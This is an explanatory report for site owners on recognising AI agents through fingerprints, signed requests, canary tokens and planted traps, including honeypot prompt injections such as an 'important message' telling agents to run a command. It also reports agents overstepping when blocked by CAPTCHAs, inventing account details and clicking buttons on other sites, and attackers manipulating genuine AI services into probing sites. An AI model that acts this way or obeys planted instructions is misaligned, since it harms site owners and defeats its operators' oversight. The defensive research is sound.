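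New signals matter more for working out whether an agent was involved, which affects what the owner should do next. Blocking a fixed script may end the attack, but ARTEX agents have responded to a block by trying another route. If the owner can find out which company hosts the model, that company may also have a record of the agent's instructions.

Distinctive strings can also help other potential victims. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security company Frenos, said in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act. A warning about bursts of traffic would leave the fourth company with many harmless visits to check, but if it had a distinctive string from the first three attacks, it could search its logs in minutes.

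## Recognising agents by their technical and behavioural fingerprints

Some ARTEX operators left the program's name in their user-agent strings, but many agents send the same string as an ordinary copy of Chrome. A site owner can look instead for a fingerprint, a combination of traits that recurs whenever the same kind of software visits. The traits come from how the visitor opens its encrypted connection, which headers it sends, what its browser reports to a script in the page, and how it clicks, scrolls and types.

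### The decoy sites of 2020

To learn how to recognise bots, researchers need visits they know came from bots. For *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021), Li, Amin Azad and colleagues collected such visits on websites that no person had a reason to visit. They registered 100 domain names that had never been registered before, installed common software such as WordPress on each site, and did not advertise the sites. Any visitor was therefore a bot, or perhaps a bot's owner following up on what it had found. Other researchers had already used decoy websites to study break-ins. Li and colleagues added several kinds of fingerprinting, and Fayolle and colleagues used the same approach for AI agents in 2026.

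From January to August 2020 the decoys received 26.4 million requests from about 287,000 addresses, and most of the visitors were easy to identify as bots. Li and colleagues found that 99.3% of the bots didn't support JavaScript, the scripting language that almost every person's browser runs. Of 30,233 visitors that identified themselves as Chrome or Firefox, 27,860 (92%, although the paper gives 86.2%) opened their connections in a way those browsers don't. Most of these were simple programs written with standard tools. Some developers had misspelt the name of the header that carried the false identity, so the server also received the true identity.

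AI agents have removed both weaknesses. Most drive a real browser, which runs scripts and opens connections normally. They also seldom visit decoy sites unless sent there. Fayolle and colleagues left their decoy site open to the public for four months, apart from the weeks of their main experiment. They recorded visits from search engines, crawlers gathering training data and security scanners, but none that clearly matched an agent they had studied. Researchers now send agents to decoy sites themselves, so they know which agent made each visit but see only how it handles the tasks they set.

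### Opening the connection

Before a browser requests a page from an encrypted site, it sends an opening message using the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol. The message lists the encryption methods (ciphers) the browser supports, in order of preference, and some optional features called extensions. The list depends on the software that makes the connection, so a Python script that identifies itself as Chrome will usually send a different list from Chrome's.

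A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code. A code starting with "t13d1516h2", for example, means the visitor offered TLS 1.3, 15 ciphers and 16 extensions, and asked for HTTP/2, a newer format for web requests. Most of the agent connections recorded in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) had codes starting this way because the agents used Chromium browsers. The older download tool wget offered 75 ciphers in tests by Fayolle and colleagues.

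An agent that runs in its user's own browser opens connections just as the user does. Cloud-hosted agents are easier to pick out. In an experiment by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent offered 28 ciphers and only 12 extensions. Nothing else in the experiment shared that combination, so they could identify the agent from the opening message of a connection alone.

Some differences between agents come from the machines they run on. Chromium lists the AES cipher first on computers with hardware support for it, and ChaCha20 first on others. Kang and colleagues found that Browser Use and Skyvern listed AES first, while the other four agents listed ChaCha20 first. An operator could change this order just by moving the agent to another machine.

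An agent may also use more than one program during a visit. About 14% of Skyvern's connections and 7% of AutoGen's did not match the usual Chromium code, which suggests that something other than the browser made some of the requests. A person's browser would rarely change in the middle of a visit.

### Request headers

Each request to a website includes headers, which are labelled lines that describe, for instance, the visitor's browser and preferred languages. One of these is the user-agent string. Chromium browsers also give their name and version in separate headers, so changing only the user-agent string creates a mismatch. AutoGen's string usually identified its browser as Microsoft Edge, but in 93% of its requests another header listed HeadlessChrome, which is Chrome running without a visible window. People browse with a window, so "headless" is good evidence of automation, but not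 of an AI agent specifically, because older testing tools also run headless browsers.

Every request that Kang and colleagues recorded from the agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT contained the name HeadlessChrome, and none included the header that lists preferred languages. Skyvern's headers were much closer to those sent by a person's browser.

Another group of headers describes what a request is for and where it came from. When a page loads a picture, for example, the browser marks the request as being for an image and coming from a page. Browser Use broke the rules for these headers in 89% of its requests. One such violation is a request marked as being for an embedded image but not coming from any page.

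The order of the headers can also identify a program. Li and colleagues found 28,627 addresses that kept changing their user-agent string while their header order stayed the same, which meant that one tool was using several names. Kang and colleagues, however, report that almost every page request from AI agents had its headers in a new order. They suggest that the agents rearrange headers to suit the task, which would be surprising because the browser normally writes the headers and the model never receives them. The researchers' server was written in Go, whose standard web library does not preserve header order, so their logging may have caused the variation. The measurement needs to be repeated before site owners can rely on header order to recognise AI agents.

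### What the browser reports

Most bots in 2020 couldn't run page scripts, so the scripts collected no data from them. Automation tools such as Selenium do run scripts, but their browsers normally set a flag that marks them as automated.

An agent that runs in a data centre stands out because one company runs every copy of it on similar machines. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and Skyvern reported 32 cores. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent's list of fonts contained only Calibri.

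When an agent runs on a user's own computer, its browser reports that computer's screen, processor and fonts. Wang and colleagues ran Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser on the same Mac, and all three produced identical browser properties. A site relying on these properties alone could not have told the three agents apart, and might also have confused them with the Mac's owner.

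Some agents have a stealth mode meant to hide automation, but it can make them easier to recognise. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a notification setting that isn't among the standard values. Browser Use's stealth mode moved its traffic from home connections to data-centre addresses with poor reputations. Hiding one trait tends to create a conflict with another, because a browser's properties depend on each other.

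### Clicking, scrolling and typing

A person moves a pointer by hand, whereas a model picks a target and its harness, the program that connects it to the browser, carries out the action. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students. The page recorded a stream of pointer positions as a student moved the mouse, but the agents' pointers simply appeared at the target just before each click.

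Browser Use and Manus also typed far faster and much more evenly than the students, with an average of 5 milliseconds between keys for Browser Use and 1.4 for Manus. Skyvern inserted most of a long text in one go and typed only the last 20 characters.

Scrolling gives some indication of how an agent perceives the page. An agent that reads the page's underlying structure can jump straight to the part it needs, while one that works from screenshots often scrolls in short bursts because it has to look at each new view before continuing. ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students, so a rule that flags only unusually brief scrolling would miss it.

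Pauses between an agent's actions partly reflect the time its model takes to select the next one. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the ChatGPT agent acted in rapid bursts separated by long waits, while the Claude agent was fast and regular. The three traditional crawlers in the same study ran no scripts, so they left no record of clicks or typing to compare with the agents'.

These behaviours depend on the product as much as on the model inside it. Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome normally filled in text boxes without pressing any keys, whereas the agent that Kang and colleagues built with Anthropic's computer-use tool pressed dozens of keys per session. A site owner trying to recognise Claude by its typing would therefore need at least two fingerprints.

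### A session that contradicts itself

Suppose a visitor to a museum's website reads three pages and sends a question through the contact form. The invented record below combines the layers.

```
Network address      home broadband connection in Ohio
User-agent string    Chrome 144 on a Mac
Opening message      matches Chrome 144
Page script          Mac; one font; time zone UTC
Typing               312 characters appear at once, just after Ctrl+V
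Pointer              no movement before any of the five clicks
```

The user-agent string matches the opening message, so the visitor is probably using a real Chromium browser. A check that worked well in 2020 would have let the visitor through.

The reported system is a Mac, but the visitor pasted text with Ctrl+V, the shortcut on Windows and Linux. Macs use Cmd+V, so the computer is probably not a Mac, since the text did appear. Wang and colleagues recorded the same contradiction in ChatGPT Agent, which pasted with Ctrl+V even when it reported a Mac. The museum still shouldn't conclude that this visitor is ChatGPT Agent, because in tests by Fayolle and colleagues that agent connected from a data-centre network and signed its requests.

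The time zone doesn't fit Ohio, and a Mac comes with many fonts. A person using a privacy tool on a Linux computer could produce both contradictions and the earlier one, because such tools may report a false operating system, hide the fonts and set the clock to universal time. Counting contradictions separately therefore exaggerates the evidence when they might share a cause.

The privacy tool would not explain the pointer's behaviour. Someone using voice control can click without moving a mouse, but few visitors will combine voice control with a disguised browser. The most likely explanation is a program that controls a real browser on a different machine from the one it reports and relays its traffic through a home connection. The record doesn't identify the model or the operator. The museum has to read the question to find out whether the visit did any harm.

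### Testing the layers together

Fayolle and colleagues built ten decoy sites, nine of which had bot defences such as CAPTCHAs. They sent six agents to the sites: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Most of the agents had to fill in a short form. The researchers also sent older automation tools and visited the sites themselves 40 times. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the answer, on 80% of 1,370 visits and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times with different random splits.

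Kang and colleagues tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each agent went through seven test pages 30 times. The pages contained small obstacles, such as a button that appears only when the pointer rests on a panel. Thirty people went through the same pages, and three traditional crawlers visited the site 30 times each. The researchers trained a classifier, another collection of voting trees, on 29 visits of each kind and used it to label the remaining one of each. They repeated this until every visit had been labelled.

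The table shows accuracy, the share of visits that received the right label. In both studies the labels were "human" and the names of individual tools.

| Layer | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | Not used |
| Opening of the connection | 45% | 77% |
| Request headers | Counted with browser properties | 82% |
| Timing of requests | Not used | 86% |
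| Browser properties | 93% | Not used |
| Clicks, scrolling and typing | Not used | 100% |
| All layers the study used | 99% | 100% |

The network layers did well with cloud-hosted agents and badly with agents on the researchers' own machines, which shared an address and often a browser with the human visitors. They also could not tell some agents apart. Kang and colleagues' classifier did not correctly identify any Gemini visits from their connections or headers, because the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT agents sent almost identical traffic, but it could distinguish the three by their clicks and typing.

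Both studies support the claim that a site can tell these particular agents from one another. The evidence that it can tell agents from people is weaker. Fayolle and colleagues made all 40 human visits themselves on two computers, so each test contained only about eight human visits. Kang and colleagues had their 30 participants use a laptop belonging to the researchers, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the laptop.

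Kang and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut by removing the features most likely to reveal the machine or network. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* for each label:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score is high only if both are high. The score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 when the classifier used only the connection. The classifier that used every layer still made no mistakes. But a detector that wrongly flagged one person in ten would have about a 4% chance of making no errors on 30 people, so a perfect score on 30 people does not rule out a false positive rate too high for a busy site.

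The 100% score for clicks, scrolling and typing is also partly due to the test pages. Four agents skipped the last page in every run, and the features included which pages each visitor had opened. Only AutoGen and Browser Use pressed the hidden button. An ordinary website would not reproduce these differences.

Wang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.999 on familiar tasks when it used behaviour alone. When they trained it on two tasks, such as shopping and posting in a forum, and tested it on a third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties kept it above 0.93. Site owners who want to use behaviour would do best to collect examples on their own site and combine behaviour with other signals.

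A classifier also has to work quickly enough to be useful. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an average F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and an agent that goes directly to a form could submit it sooner.

Even so, fingerprinting can recognise agents that existing defences let through. OpenClaw got past all nine defences, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. The classifier could identify both agents. Wang and colleagues found that free tools from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, fully blocked only one of seven agents.

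### Identifying the model

The two studies above identify products, while Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify the underlying model, using only the actions that a script in the page could record. They ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, through the same harness, Midscene.js, so that differences in behaviour would come from the models. Each model received 1,050 tasks that involved answering questions with Wikipedia or finding items on Amazon.

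The best of the paper's five classifiers used 41 features, such as the spread of pauses between actions, the positions of clicks and the share of clicks that landed on links. Its average F1 across the models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The weakest result was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a shopping task. More capable models were neither easier nor harder to identify.

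Timing contributed most, so the researchers added random delays between actions, which sharply reduced the classifier's performance. When they retrained it on visits with these delays, it relied more on what the models did, such as which keys they pressed and where they clicked, and its performance largely recovered. The next table shows how the classifier performed when other conditions changed between training and testing.

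| What changed | Guessing | F1 | F1 after training on matching visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 73–79% | – |
| A different set of tasks on the same site | 7% | 41–56% | 71–81% |
| A different site | 7% | 26–30% | Not reported separately |
| A different harness (six models) | 17% | 10–21% | 74–81% |
| Instructions to browse in a standard way (four models) | 25% | 44% | 96% |

A classifier trained to recognise models in one harness did no better than guessing in another. This result is the strongest reason to doubt that a ready-made model detector would work. A site would need training examples of each likely combination of model and harness, preferably collected on its own pages.

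That is feasible for a large site. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent about three days collecting their main data and $2,890 on fees for the commercial models, and the classifier took about three seconds to retrain. A small museum is unlikely to spend that time and money. It might also get too little data from each visit, since the average F1 was only 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after 100.

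The classifier also struggles with models missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could recognise its visits as unfamiliar. For most models it did better than chance, but often only slightly. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored below chance on three of the four sets of tasks, so the classifier tended to mistake its visits for those of other models. Developers have since released newer versions of several of the 14 models, and none of the three studies tested a classifier trained on one version of an agent on the next version.

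The method also assumes that the site already knows its visitor is an agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't include visits by people, so their scores don't measure how often the classifier would mistake a person for a model. They present the technique mainly as a danger to agents' users, because a hostile site that recognised a model could show it text designed to exploit that model's weaknesses.

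### Fingerprints and harmful conduct

None of the three studies tests whether a fingerprint can distinguish a harmful agent from a harmless one. The agents filled in forms, clicked through test pages, answered questions and shopped. The correct label was always the name of a tool or a model.

Some of the agents overstepped. When a CAPTCHA blocked Skyvern, it sometimes tried to open an account with the CAPTCHA's maker using invented details, or posted non-stop on the decoy site. ChatGPT Agent, stuck at another defence, sometimes went to neighbouring decoy sites and clicked buttons there. Claude for Chrome, by contrast, refused to solve one particular CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. Fayolle and colleagues describe these episodes in an appendix but do not examine whether the visits that went wrong had different fingerprints from those that went well. The browser and machine were the same in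 both cases, so the technical fingerprints would probably have matched, and any difference would have been in the agent's behaviour.

In 2020, Li and colleagues labelled requests as malicious based on behaviour. A request counted as malicious if it tried to log in without an invitation or asked for a file that no honest visitor would expect to find, and 57% of all requests met this definition. They then compared fingerprints and found that programs written in Go made about 93% of the attempts to exploit known flaws that they could fingerprint. Many harmless programs also use Go, so blocking that fingerprint would have blocked them too.

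The same procedure would work for AI agents. A researcher could have one agent, on one model and one machine, carry out permitted and forbidden tasks on a decoy site, and then check whether a classifier can tell the two kinds of task apart. Until somebody does that, a site owner can use a fingerprint to link visits by the same kind of software, but has to judge each visit by what the agent did.

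## Checking who an agent says it is

Fingerprinting is for visitors that don't identify themselves. Some agents say who they are, and the site owner has to decide whether to believe them. This identification usually comes from the agent's host, the company that runs the agent as a service. For example, OpenAI is the host of ChatGPT Agent, and the customer who gives it a task is the operator.

A host can name its agent in the user-agent string, publish a list of the network addresses the agent uses, or have the agent sign each request with a secret key. The string is the easiest to fake and the signature is the hardest.

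### Names and addresses

OpenAI's crawler for training data includes the name "GPTBot" in its user-agent string, which any other program can copy. Meunier and Major point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) that an honest agent may send an ordinary browser's string instead of naming itself, so that pages display properly. DataDome, which sells tools for detecting agents, reported in *Double Agents* (2026) that 80% of AI agents don't declare themselves properly.

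A visitor's IP address is better evidence of its identity than the name it gives, because a visitor normally has to receive replies at that address to load a page. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Amazon publish lists of their crawlers' addresses. An older check uses two lookups in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The site first looks up the name registered for the visitor's address, which for Google's main crawler should end in a Google domain such as googlebot.com. It then looks up that name to check that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an address can register a misleading name for it, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name point to that address.

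Lists of IP addresses work less well for agents on rented cloud machines, because cloud providers reassign those addresses to other customers. They don't work at all for an agent running in its user's browser, because its requests come from the user's home or office address.

### A signed request, step by step

A signature identifies the sender wherever the request comes from. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard from February 2024, defines how to sign parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a proposal to apply that standard to automated visitors.

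The host first generates a private key and a linked public key. It keeps the private key secret, and the agent uses that key to make signatures. The host publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.

Suppose an agent hosted at assistant.example sends a question through a museum's contact form. Its request might look like this invented one, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

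```
POST /contact HTTP/1.1
Host: museum.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796083200;
  expires=1796083260;keyid="hT3x...9wQ";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rk82...aQ==:
```

Signature-Agent gives the domain where the museum can find the public key. Signature-Input lists what the agent signed: the site's domain (which the standard calls the authority), the method, the path and the Signature-Agent header. It also gives when the signature was created and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature lasts 60 seconds.

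To make the signature, the agent puts the listed values into a standard text, which begins:

```
"@authority": museum.example
"@method": POST
"@path": /contact
```

The rest of the text contains the Signature-Agent value, the times and the key's identifier. The agent combines the text with its private key to produce the signature in the last header.

The museum's server fetches the public key from assistant.example, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text. If someone changed the path from /contact to /admin on the way, the texts differ and the check fails. The server should also reject an expired signature.

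The signature doesn't cover the question itself. Meunier and Major let an agent sign a digest of the form's contents (a short code calculated from them), but don't require it. Without the digest, the museum can't use the signature to prove what the agent wrote. Anyone who obtained a copy of the request could also send a different message to the same page until the signature expired, or to any page on the site if the signature covered only the domain. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

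The check may also be inconclusive, for example when the host's key file is temporarily unavailable. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified, since the failure doesn't show that the sender is dishonest. If a thief steals a private key, the host can only remove the matching public key from its file. Sites with a saved copy of the file will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

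### Who signs

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, adopted the text by Meunier and Major as a working group draft on 1 September 2026. The group intends it to become a standard, but it can still change.

Companies began signing requests long before the IETF adopted the draft. The table draws on two 2026 articles by Rijo. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* describes the adoption, and *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* reports an observation about Meta by DataDome's Jérôme Segura.

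| Host | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents |
| Meta | A small number of requests from its assistant Muse and one of its crawlers, since about 12 October 2026 |

Google advises sites to keep address checks as their default and use signatures as a supplement. Segura interprets the traffic as Meta testing signatures, but Meta has not announced that it is signing anything.

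Whether Meta signs its agents' requests will matter a great deal. According to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026), Meta's Muse sent 59% of the agent requests that the security company HUMAN observed in October, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. If both companies signed all their agents' requests, sites could verify most of the traffic in that count. But HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises, so its total leaves out well-disguised agents.

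Other hosts have reasons not to sign. The security vendor Castle tested four agents and found that only OpenAI's identified itself. According to Castle, this is because sites can easily block an agent they can identify, and because some hosts advertise stealth as a feature. Browserbase, one of the other three hosts, has since described working with Cloudflare to give its agents signed identities.

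### Tracing visitors that declare nothing

Outsiders can sometimes work out who sent a visitor that doesn't identify itself. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (May 2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues traced the programs that collect web pages (scrapers) for AI chatbots.

Researchers put up 20 websites about fictional people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them in differently for each visitor. It treated requests with the same user-agent string and from the same network as one visitor. For example, one scraper might read that Alice was from New York, and another that she was from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that said Alice was from Los Angeles had probably got its information from the second scraper.

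The chatbot might also have guessed a detail. The smallest pool of details had 4,761 possible values, and a site had 592 different visitors on average, so a random guess from that pool would match some visitor's version about one time in eight. The researchers linked a scraper to a chatbot only if at least two details matched. Two random guesses would match the same visitor's version about once in 38,000 attempts.

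Eighteen of the chatbots repeated details from the sites. Many of these details led back to scrapers that the companies had disclosed, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, which is good evidence that the method works. But eight of the 18 also repeated details shown to visitors that were not publicly known to supply those chatbots. Six chatbots (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated details shown to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers.

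Perplexity repeated details that the sites had shown only to Google's crawler. The crawler's visits came from Google's own network, so the researchers concluded that Perplexity was using Google's search results. A site owner who blocks Perplexity's crawler by name may therefore still find their content in Perplexity, and might have to remove the site from Google's results to prevent this.

The method depends on a chatbot repeating what it has read. An agent that fills in a form or books a class may never repeat anything where the site's owner can see it. The researchers also sent all their questions from one university network, so they may have missed other scrapers that companies use elsewhere.

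### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key for a domain signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to do what it requests. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and start signing. If a website blocks that domain, the operator can register another.

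Even when the host is well known, the site learns only which service sent the request. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers as seeing intermediaries instead of the users behind them. Blocking the signature because one customer sent false tips would also block every honest customer. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), sites can now deal with this by using a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent.

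DataDome reports that attackers have also used genuine AI services to probe websites for security flaws. Perplexity's browsing agent sent probes to an electronics shop, a Meta crawler sent them to a tourism site, and GPTBot sent them to a financial news site. Each service gave its correct name and used an address that belonged to its company or appeared in the company's documentation. DataDome concludes that attackers had manipulated the services into making the requests. Signatures would not have exposed the probes, because the genuine services sent them.

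DataDome, which sells protection against this kind of abuse, inferred the attackers' role from the incoming requests. It does not report that any of these probes succeeded, but they are still a good reason not to exempt verified visitors from a site's ordinary security checks.

A signature is more useful after something has gone wrong, because it gives the site owner somebody to contact. If Anthropic's agent had signed the false homicide tip in July, the Philadelphia police could have traced it to the company without waiting for a notification. But they would have needed to save the signature headers, which the common log format leaves out.

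### Whether to refuse unsigned agents

Some people want sites to require signatures. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore proposes "No signature, no entry" for requests with real consequences. Site owners could then hold a company responsible whenever an agent did harm, and hosts would have a reason to sign, since sites would otherwise turn their customers away.

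A site can refuse an unsigned agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. People don't sign their requests either, and Loosemore accepts that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. A rule against unsigned agents would block an agent that gives its name but has no signature, but admit one posing as Chrome. Hosts that already hide their agents to avoid being blocked would have another reason to do so. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, including automation.

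Loosemore therefore combines the rule with limits on the actions themselves, such as a spending cap, a request for the person to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work whether a person or an agent is clicking.

The rule also would not keep out malicious agents by itself, because an ARTEX operator could sign requests from a domain registered that morning. To exclude that operator, a site would have to accept only signers it already trusted, and most owners would rely on somebody else's list of trusted signers.

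Cloudflare keeps the best-known list of verified bots. To qualify, a service must make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains and publicly document its behaviour. A student's research agent that makes 50 requests a day would not qualify, however well it behaved. Agent Community, a critic of the programme, calls it both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. Cloudflare has a separate category for agents directed by users. According to its *The age of agents*, the hosts of these agents must sign their requests and follow Cloudflare's policy.

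With Web Bot Auth, any site can fetch a host's key and decide for itself, so it doesn't need a central list. Cloudflare has power because many site owners leave that decision to it. It also sells the tools that act on the list, and one of its employees co-wrote the draft standard. In June 2026 Google, Shopify and browser makers backed PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents, according to *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026). Cloudflare argues in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that no single gatekeeper should control who can take part.

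In the same article, Cloudflare describes a conflict between accountability and privacy, arguing that a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Someone who asks an assistant to look up an illness has the same reasons to stay anonymous as someone who looks it up themselves. A signature shared by all of a host's customers protects that person's anonymity fairly well, but a separate code for each account protects it less because a site could use the code to link their visits.

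For such users, Cloudflare prefers anonymous credentials, which are tokens showing that a visitor has passed some earlier check without revealing who they are. These tokens can help a site limit traffic, but if one had been attached to the false homicide tip, the police would have had nobody to contact. Cloudflare also warns that sites could start demanding tokens available only to people with an Apple or Google account. But it expects sites that can't control automated traffic to put more pages behind a login, which would also make the web less open.

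Requiring signatures makes most sense on a channel built for programs, such as a booking API, where the owner can refuse unsigned requests without turning people away. On ordinary pages, the owner would do better to reward signing, for instance with a higher request limit. Slides about Google's reCAPTCHA at an IETF meeting give a commercial reason to do this: sites want the customers that agents bring, but anti-abuse systems treat the agents as "guilty by association" with other automated traffic.

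## Setting traps that only a language model falls into

Active detection means putting something on the site that makes an AI agent reveal itself, whereas checking signatures or comparing fingerprints relies on whatever a visitor sends. Often the site owner plants a written instruction, which a language model may follow because it was trained to follow instructions. A person can see that the text is irrelevant to them, and an ordinary bot looks only for what its script specifies, such as prices or login boxes.

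The owner can put the instruction on a normal page or in a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users. Every visit to a honeypot is suspicious, so the instruction there only has to distinguish language models from other intruders.

### The Palisade honeypot

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran an early public test of this idea. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes decoy servers at ten addresses in various countries. The servers accepted logins over SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant computer. To attract attackers, the researchers gave the decoys sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

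The planted instructions appeared in the message that greets a visitor, in the output of common commands and in some files. One, labelled as an important message for the language model, was to enter the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. Another included the detail that the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. A fixed script would not be expected to enter "cat8193 /Washington". If a visitor did, the server displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose. The poem might reveal what the visitor's operator had told it to do.

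Reworr and Volkov chose this order after testing an agent they built on GPT-4o. The "important message" wording worked better than the familiar "ignore previous instructions", and the agent was more likely to do a small extra task than to reveal its instructions.

A curious person could also type the command, so the researchers timed the replies. Their own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds (an earlier account of the project put the threshold at about 1.5), while people needed several seconds to read the text and type. Most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds, so timing helps to rule out people, but the planted instruction is still needed to rule out bots.

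In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and in eight of them the visitor responded to a planted instruction:

8 / 8,130,731 ≈ 0.00000098, or about one per million

In one of the eight sessions, the median response time was 1.7 seconds, which fits an agent, although the visitor never revealed its instructions. In another, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov think that visitor was probably a person who went along with the request.

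Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* calls a visitor a "potential" agent if it obeys the instruction and a "confirmed" one if it also replies quickly. By December 2025, its dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Only six of the potential agents came from the second eight million attempts.

### Why the count is not a prevalence estimate

The decoys counted attempts rather than attackers, so their results don't show that one attacker in a million was an AI agent. A single attacker can make many attempts, and the busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368. The 14 potential agents are also attempts, and ten of them came from three addresses. If an agent tries a server once while a bot tries it a hundred thousand times, the rate per attempt will make agents look much rarer than they are.

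The decoys also missed any agent that ignored the instruction or left before reaching it. If half of all agents saw the text and a fifth of those obeyed, eight detections would imply about 80 agents. Nobody has measured either share among real attackers, so 80 is no better an estimate than eight. Some of the eight may also have been people, which would inflate the count.

The decoys were public SSH servers, and Reworr and Volkov warn that attackers with better tools may prefer better targets. The count also predates ARTEX, so we can't infer much from it about attacks in late 2026. It does show that something was obeying instructions written for language models on servers that nobody had a good reason to visit.

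### "Cloak, Honey, Trap"

Palisade built its decoys to detect agents. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) also tried to mislead and stop them. They described 15 techniques in three families and released software that deploys them automatically.

| Family | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak | Hide valuable things from the agent | A false log entry stating that the owner has fixed every known flaw |
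| Honey | Reveal that an agent is present | A link so obviously suspicious that a skilled person would avoid it |
| Trap | Slow the agent down or stop it | Three files that each send the reader to the next, in a circle |

Most of the techniques give the agent false information that fits its goal, and only one requires a planted instruction. PentestGPT, an agent for penetration testing, was easy to distract this way. In 20 trials on a file server with 250 tempting nested folders, it consistently went all the way to the bottom. When it followed a loop of files that supposedly led to a password, it started making up hidden files after three rounds and passwords after eight.

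The researchers planted 249 pieces of text in 17 kinds of places, such as web pages, file names and login messages. They tested PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each with four models. The average success rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o to 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used only the five best techniques in the five best places, the average was between 76% and 87%.

Some of these results use a loose definition of success, counting a false claim as successful if it entered the agent's notes, whether or not the agent would have failed because of it. A stricter test ran complete attacks by PentestGPT on 11 practice machines, three times on each before the researchers added ten planted items and three times after. PentestGPT didn't break into any of the defended machines, and the paper reports a 100% success rate. But it never broke into four of the machines without the defences either,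 so only the other seven could show whether the defences helped.

Putting the same lies inside an explicit command such as "ignore previous instructions" usually made them less effective, because the model or the service running it often detected the manipulation. The commands helped with a few techniques, such as changing the agent's objective.

An attacker can warn an agent about the traps, but the agents in the study then distrusted nearly everything. With one such warning, the success rate of the defences fell from 84% to 1%, while the agent also rejected 94% of the genuine information it found. A combination of several detectors struck a better balance, with a 14% chance of being fooled by each trap and a 25% chance of rejecting something genuine. Ten traps would still usually catch that agent:

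1 − (1 − 0.1419)^10 ≈ 0.78

This calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent. An agent that had learned to recognise one trap would probably recognise similar ones, so the real figure could be lower.

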